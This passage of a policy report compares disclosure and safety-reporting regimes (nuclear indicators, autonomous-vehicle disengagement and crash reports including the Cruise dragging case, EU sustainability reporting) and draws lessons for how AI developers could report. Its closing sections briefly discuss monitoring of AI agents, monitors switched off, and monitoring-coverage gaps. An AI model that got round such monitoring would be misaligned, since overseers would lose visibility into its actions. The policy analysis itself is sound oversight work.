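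A nuclear plant can't easily hide a shutdown, because it has to notify the NRC within hours and the electricity grid loses a large supply of power. Operators have more discretion over other indicators. One counts unplanned changes of more than 20% in a reactor's power, but only if the plant begins the change within 72 hours of discovering the problem, so an operator can keep a change out of the count by waiting longer. Waiting is sometimes good engineering, because it gives staff time to plan the repair, and an outsider can't readily tell whether the operator waited for that reason or to keep the count down.

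When the NRC introduced the system in 2000, the industry raised the concern that counting manual shutdowns against a plant might make operators hesitate to shut down the reactor when they needed to. The NRC continued to count them. Leaving them out would have tempted operators who saw an automatic shutdown coming to shut the reactor down by hand first, which would have kept the event out of the figures.

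The clustering of good results also suggests that plants may have learned to stay just inside the green thresholds. If 5% of reactors still missed the threshold on each of the 17 indicators, and the indicators were independent, only about 42% of reactors would be green on everything. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* reports that 87 of 93 reactors were in the top category for 2022, which also takes inspection findings into account. But the indicators aren't independent, and plants have also become more reliable. Shutdowns had been falling since the 1980s, well before the NRC started using the colours. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right, but they do show that a green rating no longer distinguishes one plant from another.

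The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is stronger evidence of the indicators' limits. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's published indicators had been green. None of them measured corrosion of the lid, so they could be misleading without any manipulation.

Inspections are partly meant to find problems that the indicators miss. When the NRC moved Callaway to closer oversight because of its shutdowns, Davis-Besse was in the same category because inspectors had found a cybersecurity problem there. Even a top-rated plant receives thousands of hours of inspection, and no law subjects AI developers to anything comparable.

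### California's disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads have had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles each year. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system fails and switches off, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Journalists calculated each company's miles per disengagement and published rankings. For 2018, Waymo, Google's sister company, reported about one disengagement every 11,000 miles, while Apple reported about one every mile.

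The gap between Waymo's and Apple's reported disengagement rates was weak evidence of which car drove better, because drivers take over for many reasons and each company decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Waymo replayed takeovers in a simulator to see whether the car would have caused a problem if the driver had done nothing. Apple at first counted nearly every takeover. It changed its method during 2018 and told the DMV that it had since had one "important" disengagement about every 2,000 miles, an improvement that came mostly from the new definition.

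The intervention rate also depends on the roads. A car that drives 10,000 miles on an empty motorway will usually need fewer driver interventions than one that drives 1,000 miles through central San Francisco. A company could lower its rate by choosing easy roads, although it would learn less from them. It could also encourage its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, which would improve the rate but make testing more dangerous.

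The figures also left out the most successful cars. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* covers test miles in the year to November 2025, and notes that companies don't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. As a company moved its best cars into service, its reported rate increasingly reflected the cars it was still testing. An AI developer's figures would have the same defect if they covered only models in testing, or only models on sale.

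The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls them the most significant update since 2018, when the state first allowed cars to drive with nobody inside. The DMV had proposed replacing disengagement reports with more precise measures, including notices that police issue when a self-driving car breaks a traffic law. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* also lists system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking among the proposed measures.

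Police notices, blocked roads and hard braking are better measures because companies have less control over them. A police officer decides whether to issue a notice, other drivers can see a car blocking the road, and a sensor can record how sharply it brakes. Companies can still game these measures. For example, a company could lower its hard-braking count by programming its cars to brake more gently, even when a child runs into the road. Comparing hard-braking and crash figures would help to reveal that.

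The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or the weather in which its cars may drive, without suspending its permit. This makes the new measures more useful, because a regulator that can only suspend a permit or do nothing may ignore moderately bad figures. Inside Global Tech notes that companies must also submit a safety case and that separate state rules for robotaxi services still apply.

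### Federal crash reports and the Cruise case

Crashes seem a more reliable basis for comparison than disengagements. Since June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The original order gave them one day to report the most serious crashes and required an update after ten days. In 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

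NHTSA publishes the crash data but warns against using the totals to rank companies, because they don't account for how far each company's cars drove and they depend on how each company learns of crashes. A company whose cars automatically send it data will report crashes that a company with older, unconnected cars might miss, so its record looks worse. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, and Tesla has routinely withheld its descriptions of crashes.

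The most serious failure of the system involved a crash that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did report. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

Cruise's first public account described the original collision and said that its car had braked hard, but left out that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff relied on the full video to show officials the dragging and did not mention it aloud, but internet trouble interrupted the video at some of the meetings. The investigators blamed poor leadership and an adversarial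 attitude to regulators more than a deliberate plan to deceive.

Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Connection problems could not excuse this omission, and Cruise had ten days to correct the first report. The dragging was the most important part of the event. Almost any driver might have struck a person thrown in front of the car, but the car drove on with her underneath because of a fault in Cruise's software, and the same thing could have happened again in any of the company's cars.

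| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended its permits to operate without a driver |
| November 2023 | It recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned |
| September 2024 | It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports |
| November 2024 | It admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
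| December 2024 | General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business |

The fines were small for Cruise, which had cost General Motors billions. The company suffered far more when the state withdrew the permits it needed to operate. Most AI developers need no permit to release a model in the United States, so officials have less to threaten them with if they publish a misleading report.

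A table of crash counts would have accurately listed the event as one crash with an injury. Officials could discover what was missing because a recording existed and they could demand the rest of it. OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face break-in was similarly incomplete, since it credited the company's monitoring but left out the earlier warnings. A duty to report incidents works better if the company must also preserve its logs and give regulators the unedited record on request.

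### Where the comparison with AI developers is weak

There are too few frontier developers for most of these statistical methods. The mine study analyzed citations at more than 26,000 mines, and had a comparison group because the rule didn't apply to companies that don't report to the SEC. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and a state law usually applies to all of them. If one developer had 40 serious incidents a year, a 13% fall like the one in the mines would be about five incidents, but the number would typically vary by about six through chance alone. Researchers might never be able to show that an AI disclosure rule had worked, even if it had. The NRC's method of setting its first threshold wouldn't work either, because one company out of 12 is more than 8% of the industry.

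Learning from the absence of catastrophes is even harder in AI because there are few developers and few serious incidents. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance that all ten would get through three years without one would be about 21%. A clean record over those three years would be weak evidence that the risk was low. Refineries have had enough leaks and fires for engineers to learn which lapses tend to come first, but AI developers have only a handful of serious cases, so their leading indicators are closer to educated guesses.

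An explosion at a refinery is a local disaster, and other refineries can change their practices afterwards. But a sufficiently capable AI model might cause harm across many countries before anyone could learn from it. Information about near misses is therefore more valuable for AI than for any of these industries, and waiting for reliable statistics is less sensible.

Finally, AI products change faster than the reporting systems built around them. A reactor that ran for 7,000 hours last year will do much the same next year, so its shutdown rates can be compared from year to year. An hour of work by an AI agent may involve ten times as many actions as it did a year earlier, with access to more sensitive systems. If incidents per hour stay level, the agents may be causing fewer incidents per action or more harm per incident. Frontier developers release several models a year, whereas the refining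 industry needed five years after Texas City to agree on a standard for its indicators, and California took more than a decade to replace disengagements as a metric.

Measures of how a company responds should stay useful for longer than measures of its models' behaviour. The number of hours between an alert and a decision to stop a test, for instance, means the same thing whichever model set off the alert. Developers could start publishing such figures now and define them the same way for years, even as they replace the measures tied to particular models.

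## Corporate sustainability reporting: mandatory standards and selective disclosure

Mines and refineries report a few kinds of accident, while corporate sustainability reports cover topics ranging from water use to board independence. They are therefore closer to the general account of a company's conduct that people want from AI developers. Companies have published these reports for more than 30 years, at first in whatever form they liked and later under common standards, so researchers have had time to compare what companies disclosed with what they did.

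### From voluntary reports to standards

The first corporate environmental reports appeared in 1989. Marquis and Toffel write in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* that by 2008 nearly all of the 100 largest companies in Japan and the United Kingdom had published an environmental report, as had more than 75% of the largest in the United States. Each company chose its own topics and units, so readers could rarely compare two reports.

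The Global Reporting Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1997, drew up a shared list of reporting subjects that companies could adopt voluntarily. The International Sustainability Standards Board, created in 2021 under the foundation behind the accounting rules that most countries use, writes standards mainly for investors. Its climate standard incorporates an earlier task force's voluntary recommendations. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that companies that changed what they measured while the recommendations were still voluntary are now spending a fraction of what latecomers will spend. Each country decides whether to make the board's standards compulsory. The European Union had already required some large companies, mainly listed firms, banks and insurers, to report on sustainability from the 2017 financial year. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive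 of 2022 extended that duty to many more companies and required reports to follow common EU standards.

Sustainability reporting standards use two tests of what a company must report. Under the financial test, a company reports whatever could affect its profits, debts or share price. Under the impact test, it reports its significant effects on people and the environment, even if they cost it nothing. The International Sustainability Standards Board uses the financial test, and the Global Reporting Initiative uses the impact test. The EU uses both, so a company must report any subject that meets either test.

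Suppose a dye factory legally discharges waste into a river and ruins the fishing downstream. If nobody can sue and no customer cares, only the impact test requires the company to report the damage. If the factory stands on land that is likely to flood, the financial test requires the company to report that risk.

The EU directive requires an annual report and an independent check of it. The first reports came out in 2025 and covered 2024, according to Accountancy Europe (2026), which represents the accounting profession. The check provides limited assurance, which means the checker asks questions, looks for oddities in the figures and concludes that nothing they found suggests the report is wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level required for financial accounts, takes much more testing and ends in a positive opinion that the report is right. If a company reports using 2 million cubic metres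 of water, a checker providing limited assurance might compare that with last year's figure and ask about any change. For reasonable assurance, the checker might also test the meters and trace their readings to the total.

### What the EU removed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, the EU began to scale back the directive, before most of the companies in its scope had published any reports under it. A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* explains that legislators first passed a "stop-the-clock" directive that postponed some duties. They made deeper cuts a year later in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026).

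| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Listed companies, except the very smallest, and any company that meets two of three criteria: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover, €25 million in assets | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover |
| Assurance | Limited, with a possible move to reasonable assurance | Limited only |
| Deadline for a common EU assurance standard | October 2026 | July 2027 |
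| Standards for particular industries | Planned | None |
| Information a company may leave out | Fewer grounds | Trade secrets, classified information and, in exceptional cases, facts that would seriously harm the business |

The law firm Eubelius describes the old size criteria. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the industry standards were dropped, and DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* describes the rights to withhold information as "expanded". A company with 900 employees and €2 billion in turnover had to report under the old rule but doesn't under the new one, which covers only companies that exceed both limits.

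Legislators made these cuts mainly to save companies money. The directive quotes an official report on European competitiveness that called the reporting rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Small suppliers had also complained about long questionnaires from the large companies they sell to. Companies with up to 1,000 employees can now refuse requests that go beyond a short voluntary standard.

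Some of the changes may improve the reports. The directive requires the European Commission to drop the least important items from the standards and to prefer figures to narrative text where it can. EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) reported in July that the Commission had adopted the revised standards. Shorter reports that rely more on figures are easier to compare from year to year, provided they keep the important figures.

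### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose everything without a mandate, because readers assume that a company withholding information is hiding something bad.

Suppose five companies treat 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of their waste water. Each knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Readers know the five figures but not which company has which, so they assume that any company that hasn't disclosed its figure treats the average share for such companies.

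| Companies still silent | What readers assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 50% | The companies at 90% and 70% |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 30% | The company at 50% |
| 30%, 10% | 20% | The company at 30% |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

Each time a company with good figures publishes them, the average among companies that have not published falls, which gives the next-best company a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. The worst company does not need to publish, because readers can infer its figure from its silence.

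Unravelling stops early if publishing takes a lot of staff time or reveals secrets that rivals can use. Suppose this harms a company as much as losing 15 points of reputation. Readers already assume that a silent company is at 20%, so the company at 30% would gain only ten points by publishing, and it stays silent. Readers can no longer distinguish it from the company at 10%.

It also stops if readers don't know whether a company has the figure. Suppose there are ten companies, two at each level, and only one of each pair has measured its waste water. The five that haven't measured have nothing to publish, and their true average is 50%. If the companies that know they are at 30% and 10% also stay silent, readers face seven silent companies with an average of about 41%, which makes those two look better than they are. The companies that know they are at 50% or higher still gain by publishing,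 so they do.

Both obstacles are common in AI. The argument also assumes that companies can't lie and that readers notice when a company leaves something out, which they can do only if they know what to look for.

### Comparing disclosures with damage

Companies can publish some figures and withhold others. In an example that Lyon and Maxwell take from a list of greenwashers, Royal Caribbean advertised its advanced waste-water treatment but had installed it on only three of its 26 cruise ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

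To study this systematically, a researcher needs to know what a company left out. The published version of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) covers 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. The figures below come from the earlier manuscript by Marquis and Toffel. They bought data from Trucost, a firm that estimates which pollutants a company produces, which resources it uses and how much damage each one does in dollars. For each company they calculated two shares:

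*Share of indicators disclosed = indicators disclosed ÷ all relevant indicators*

*Share of damage disclosed = damage from the disclosed indicators ÷ all estimated damage*

One measure of selective disclosure takes the share of its pollutants that a company reports and subtracts the share of its environmental damage that those pollutants cause. In one example, a railway company produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22, or 81%. Those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, so the gap is 0.30. A reader who counted disclosures would think the company very open, although the five unreported pollutants caused almost half the damage.

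Marquis and Toffel found that the most damaging companies were the least selective by this measure. A one-standard-deviation increase in damage was associated with a fall of about 0.1 in the gap. They attribute this to scrutiny, because heavy polluters expect campaigners to check their claims. Two other results support that explanation. Heavy polluters were especially unlikely to disclose selectively if their home country had more environmental groups or stronger civil liberties, where critics are freer to expose them, although neither factor made a difference on average.

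Companies were also less selective in what they disclosed if they were from countries with closer international ties or had listed their shares on a foreign stock exchange. Marquis and Toffel suggest that a foreign listing exposes managers to stricter financial reporting, and that managers carry the habit over to other subjects. Something similar could happen with AI developers that have to prepare detailed reports for the EU.

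The size of the problem is less clear than the factors that reduce it. The average gap was −0.11 for companies with a foreign listing and −0.05 for those without. Marquis and Toffel describe the second group as nearly twice as selective, which is an odd reading because a negative gap means that a company disclosed relatively more of its damaging pollutants than of its harmless ones. Many companies probably published their greenhouse gas emissions and little else, and in an industry like steel that one figure covers most of the damage. This may also explain part of the result for heavy polluters.

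The damage figures are estimates too, which Trucost based largely on a company's revenue in each industry and typical pollution per dollar of sales. Two steelmakers with equal sales could therefore get similar estimates even if one ran much cleaner plants. Because the study compares companies that differ in many ways, it also can't prove that scrutiny caused the difference.

### When the threat of exposure makes companies say less

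Lyon and Maxwell's model shows why more scrutiny may not produce more information, even if it deters selective disclosure. In the model, a company has two projects, each of which turns out to be an environmental success or failure. The manager may not have learned the results by the time investors want to know them. The manager can't lie but can withhold results. If the company announces a success and says nothing about the other project, an activist may investigate and punish it for hiding a failure.

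A company that knows it has one success and one failure can publish both, publish only the success, or say nothing. With no activist to catch it, the company always publishes only the success. This stops completely only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught is at least the difference in value between a success and a failure. If that difference is $100 million and the activist catches one company in five, the penalty has to be at least $500 million.

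Once the penalty is that high, the company must choose between publishing both results and publishing neither. It will say nothing if investors already think well of it and doubt that it knows its own results. The turning point is:

*Success rate above which the company stays silent = 1 ÷ (2 − chance that it knows a project's result)*

Suppose a company's projects succeed 80% of the time. If it has a 50% chance of knowing each result, its success rate is above the turning point of 67%, so it stays silent. If it has a 90% chance, its success rate is below the turning point of 91%, so it publishes both results.

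The reason is how investors interpret silence. If a success is worth $100 million and a failure nothing, a company that publishes one of each is worth $100 million. When companies often don't know their results, investors assume that a silent company with a good reputation probably has nothing to report yet, and they value it at about $127 million. When companies nearly always know their results, investors take silence as bad news and value the same silent company at about $57 million.

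In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the companies most likely to go quiet under pressure are those with a good reputation and poor measurement. Companies with a bad reputation have less to lose by admitting a failure and more to gain from reporting a success, so pressure tends to make them disclose fully. Lyon and Maxwell point to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which the major oil companies on average doubled the space that their annual reports gave to environmental matters, though space is a poor measure of candour. The number of things a company discloses is also a bad guide to how well it behaves, because in the model either cleaner or dirtier companies can disclose more. Earlier studies had found both patterns.

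The activist punishes companies for one-sided reports, not for bad results, so a company that knows only of failures escapes punishment by publishing nothing. No penalty for one-sided reporting can close this gap, because a company that publishes nothing makes no misleading claim.

Better measurement would make the threat more useful, but a company in the model has no reason to pay for it, because once investors know the company has a good measurement system, it can no longer claim ignorance as the reason for its silence. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study in which many American companies avoided a standard environmental management system because they wanted to limit public access to their internal information. They conclude that governments may have to push companies to measure. Their model leaves out the ordinary benefits of measurement, such as finding a leak before it becomes expensive, so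 real companies have more reason to measure than companies in the model do.

### Whether mandates and assurance change conduct

A mandate can make companies disclose what they would otherwise leave out, but they might comply by publishing better reports and changing nothing else. The study of American mines found that injuries fell after owners had to repeat already public safety records in their financial reports. From 2013, British listed companies had to include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues found in 2021 that the affected companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, without a significant change in their gross margins. Much of the plant-level data was already public through the EU's carbon market, so this improvement, like the one in the mines, seems to have come from making public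 information more visible.

The voluntary American greenhouse gas register had the opposite result, since utilities could report their successful projects and leave out their rising total emissions. The British companies had to report their total emissions in a document that investors already read. Two cases can't prove that this requirement explains the different results, but it is a plausible reason to prefer company-wide totals.

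These results don't show that the much longer EU reports will change conduct. Companies have had little time to respond, and most of those originally in scope will never have to report. A fall of 8% or 13% is also modest for something companies already know how to reduce.

The case for assurance rests more on making reports accurate than on improving how companies behave. A checker can confirm that a company emitted 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but has no duty to judge whether that is too much. Assurance could still influence behaviour indirectly, since a company that can't fake an improvement has more reason to make one. Europe has not yet tested this properly, because checkers may not have a common standard for limited assurance until July 2027.

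Assurance can also make reports worse. The 2026 directive refers to companies' concerns about how checkers work and warns that checkers may unintentionally encourage companies to report unnecessary information. Cautious checkers rarely object to extra material, so companies that want to avoid an argument add it, and the important facts become harder to find.

### Why six agencies rate the same company differently

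Most investors buy ratings from agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, rather than read hundreds of sustainability reports. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six leading agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014.

The correlation between two agencies' ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, depending on the pair. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. A company in the top tenth on one agency's ESG list could be below average on another's.

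| Subject of the rating | Average correlation between agencies |
|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.53 |
| Social | 0.42 |
| Governance | 0.30 |
| Overall | 0.54 |

The agencies agreed least on governance. At a correlation of 0.30, one agency's score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in another's.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 subjects, such as water and lobbying. They then estimated how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources.

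| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

Measurement is a bigger source of disagreement among sustainability rating agencies than weighting, because agencies reach different conclusions about the same subject at the same company. People often argue about weights, such as whether climate should matter more than pay, but agreeing on them would remove very little of the disagreement. The agencies didn't fully agree even on simple, public facts. The correlation between their assessments was 0.92 for whether a company had joined the UN Global Compact, and only 0.59 for whether the same person was both chair and chief executive.

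Some of the disagreement came from what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect. An agency that scored a company highly on one subject tended to score it highly on others, and the effect explained 15% of the variation in scores. An analyst who admires a company's climate policy may judge its labour record more kindly. The pattern may instead come from how the agencies organise their work.

The sorting involved judgement, since few agencies measure exactly the same thing. Berg and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with a standards body's categories, and also for 2017.

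The disagreement weakens the incentive to improve, because a company that fixes a problem may rise on one list but not on another. Berg and colleagues write that a chief executive whose bonus depends on one rating might "hit the target" but "miss the point". A single official rating would remove the confusion but make this problem worse. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standard ratings because such ratings would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and would discourage research into better ones. The 2022 paper identifies benefits in common rules for what companies disclose. Agencies can then work from the same facts even if they interpret them differently.

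### What AI developers could borrow

| Feature | Sustainability reporting in the EU | Possible rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Effects on the company's finances or on the world | Report a near miss even if it cost the developer nothing |
| Who reports | Companies above limits for both employees and turnover | Set limits by computing power and revenue, because a small staff can build a dangerous model |
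| Interval | Every year | Every year for a committee's decisions; every quarter for monitoring and incidents |
| Omissions | Allowed on listed grounds, and subject to assurance | Have an outside checker review each omission before publication |
| Assurance | Limited, for the whole report | Reasonable, for a few facts that logs can prove |
| Form | Figures before narrative, where possible | Publish counts and dates with their definitions, and let others do the rating |

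Under the directive's rule on omissions, a company can't claim that a disclosure would seriously harm its business just because competitors outside the EU don't have to make it. AI developers often make that argument about their rivals, so a similar rule would be useful in AI. It would make a developer explain what a rival could do with each fact it withheld. Developers still wouldn't have to disclose everything. The separate exemption for trade secrets would probably cover training methods and much of the data on computing power, though it would be hard to describe the number of times a safety committee met as a trade secret.

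Limited assurance of a whole report would do little to reveal that engineers had switched off a monitor. A checker could ask whether monitoring was running, receive a consistent answer, and honestly report finding nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance of one figure, the hours of monitoring in each quarter, would require the checker to examine the logs. Reasonable assurance would cost more per figure, which is a reason to choose the figures carefully.

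Lyon and Maxwell's model also suggests that a law should start by requiring AI developers to make certain measurements, such as how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour. Watchdog groups already punish developers for one-sided claims. If developers measure little, more pressure may lead the most respected ones to publish less, and their silence will look innocent. They would find it much harder to withhold a figure that everyone knows they have.

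A rough version of the railway calculation could work for developers. Suppose a developer runs five groups of AI agents and publishes monitoring figures for four of them, or 80%. If those four account for only 30% of the agents' total working hours, the gap is 0.50, and the omitted group accounts for the other 70% of hours. A regulator could publish this gap without revealing what the fifth group does.

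### What does not carry over

An AI agent's working hours are a crude proxy for damage. An hour spent editing training code could matter far more than an hour spent formatting slides, and nobody has agreed on how much more. Greenhouse gas reporting has less of this problem because companies convert each gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on how much it warms the planet. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. Scientists revise the conversion rates and companies make errors, but readers can still add the emissions of two factories and compare the total with last year's.

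The quality of oversight has no common unit. Two releases delayed by a committee, eight complaints received through a reporting channel and 2,000 hours of monitoring can't be added together. To produce a total, someone would have to invent a way to convert them into points out of 100. Rating agencies show low agreement on corporate governance despite decades of practice and far more companies to learn from, which suggests that scores for AI developers would also disagree.

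Outsiders can also estimate pollution without asking the company. Marquis and Toffel could detect omissions because Trucost had its own list of each company's probable emissions, based on industry data and public registers. Nobody outside an AI developer has an equivalent list of its safeguards, its near misses or the occasions when staff bypassed a rule. A critic can therefore calculate what share of the known items a developer disclosed, but not how much of the total damage those items account for.

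A regulator could build part of that list by requiring each developer to register its safeguards and internal models confidentially. It could then publish how many of the registered items each developer's public report covers. For the rest, dates and yes-or-no facts are probably the best substitute for a unit of measurement. The rating agencies agreed most closely on membership of the UN Global Compact, where they only had to check a list.
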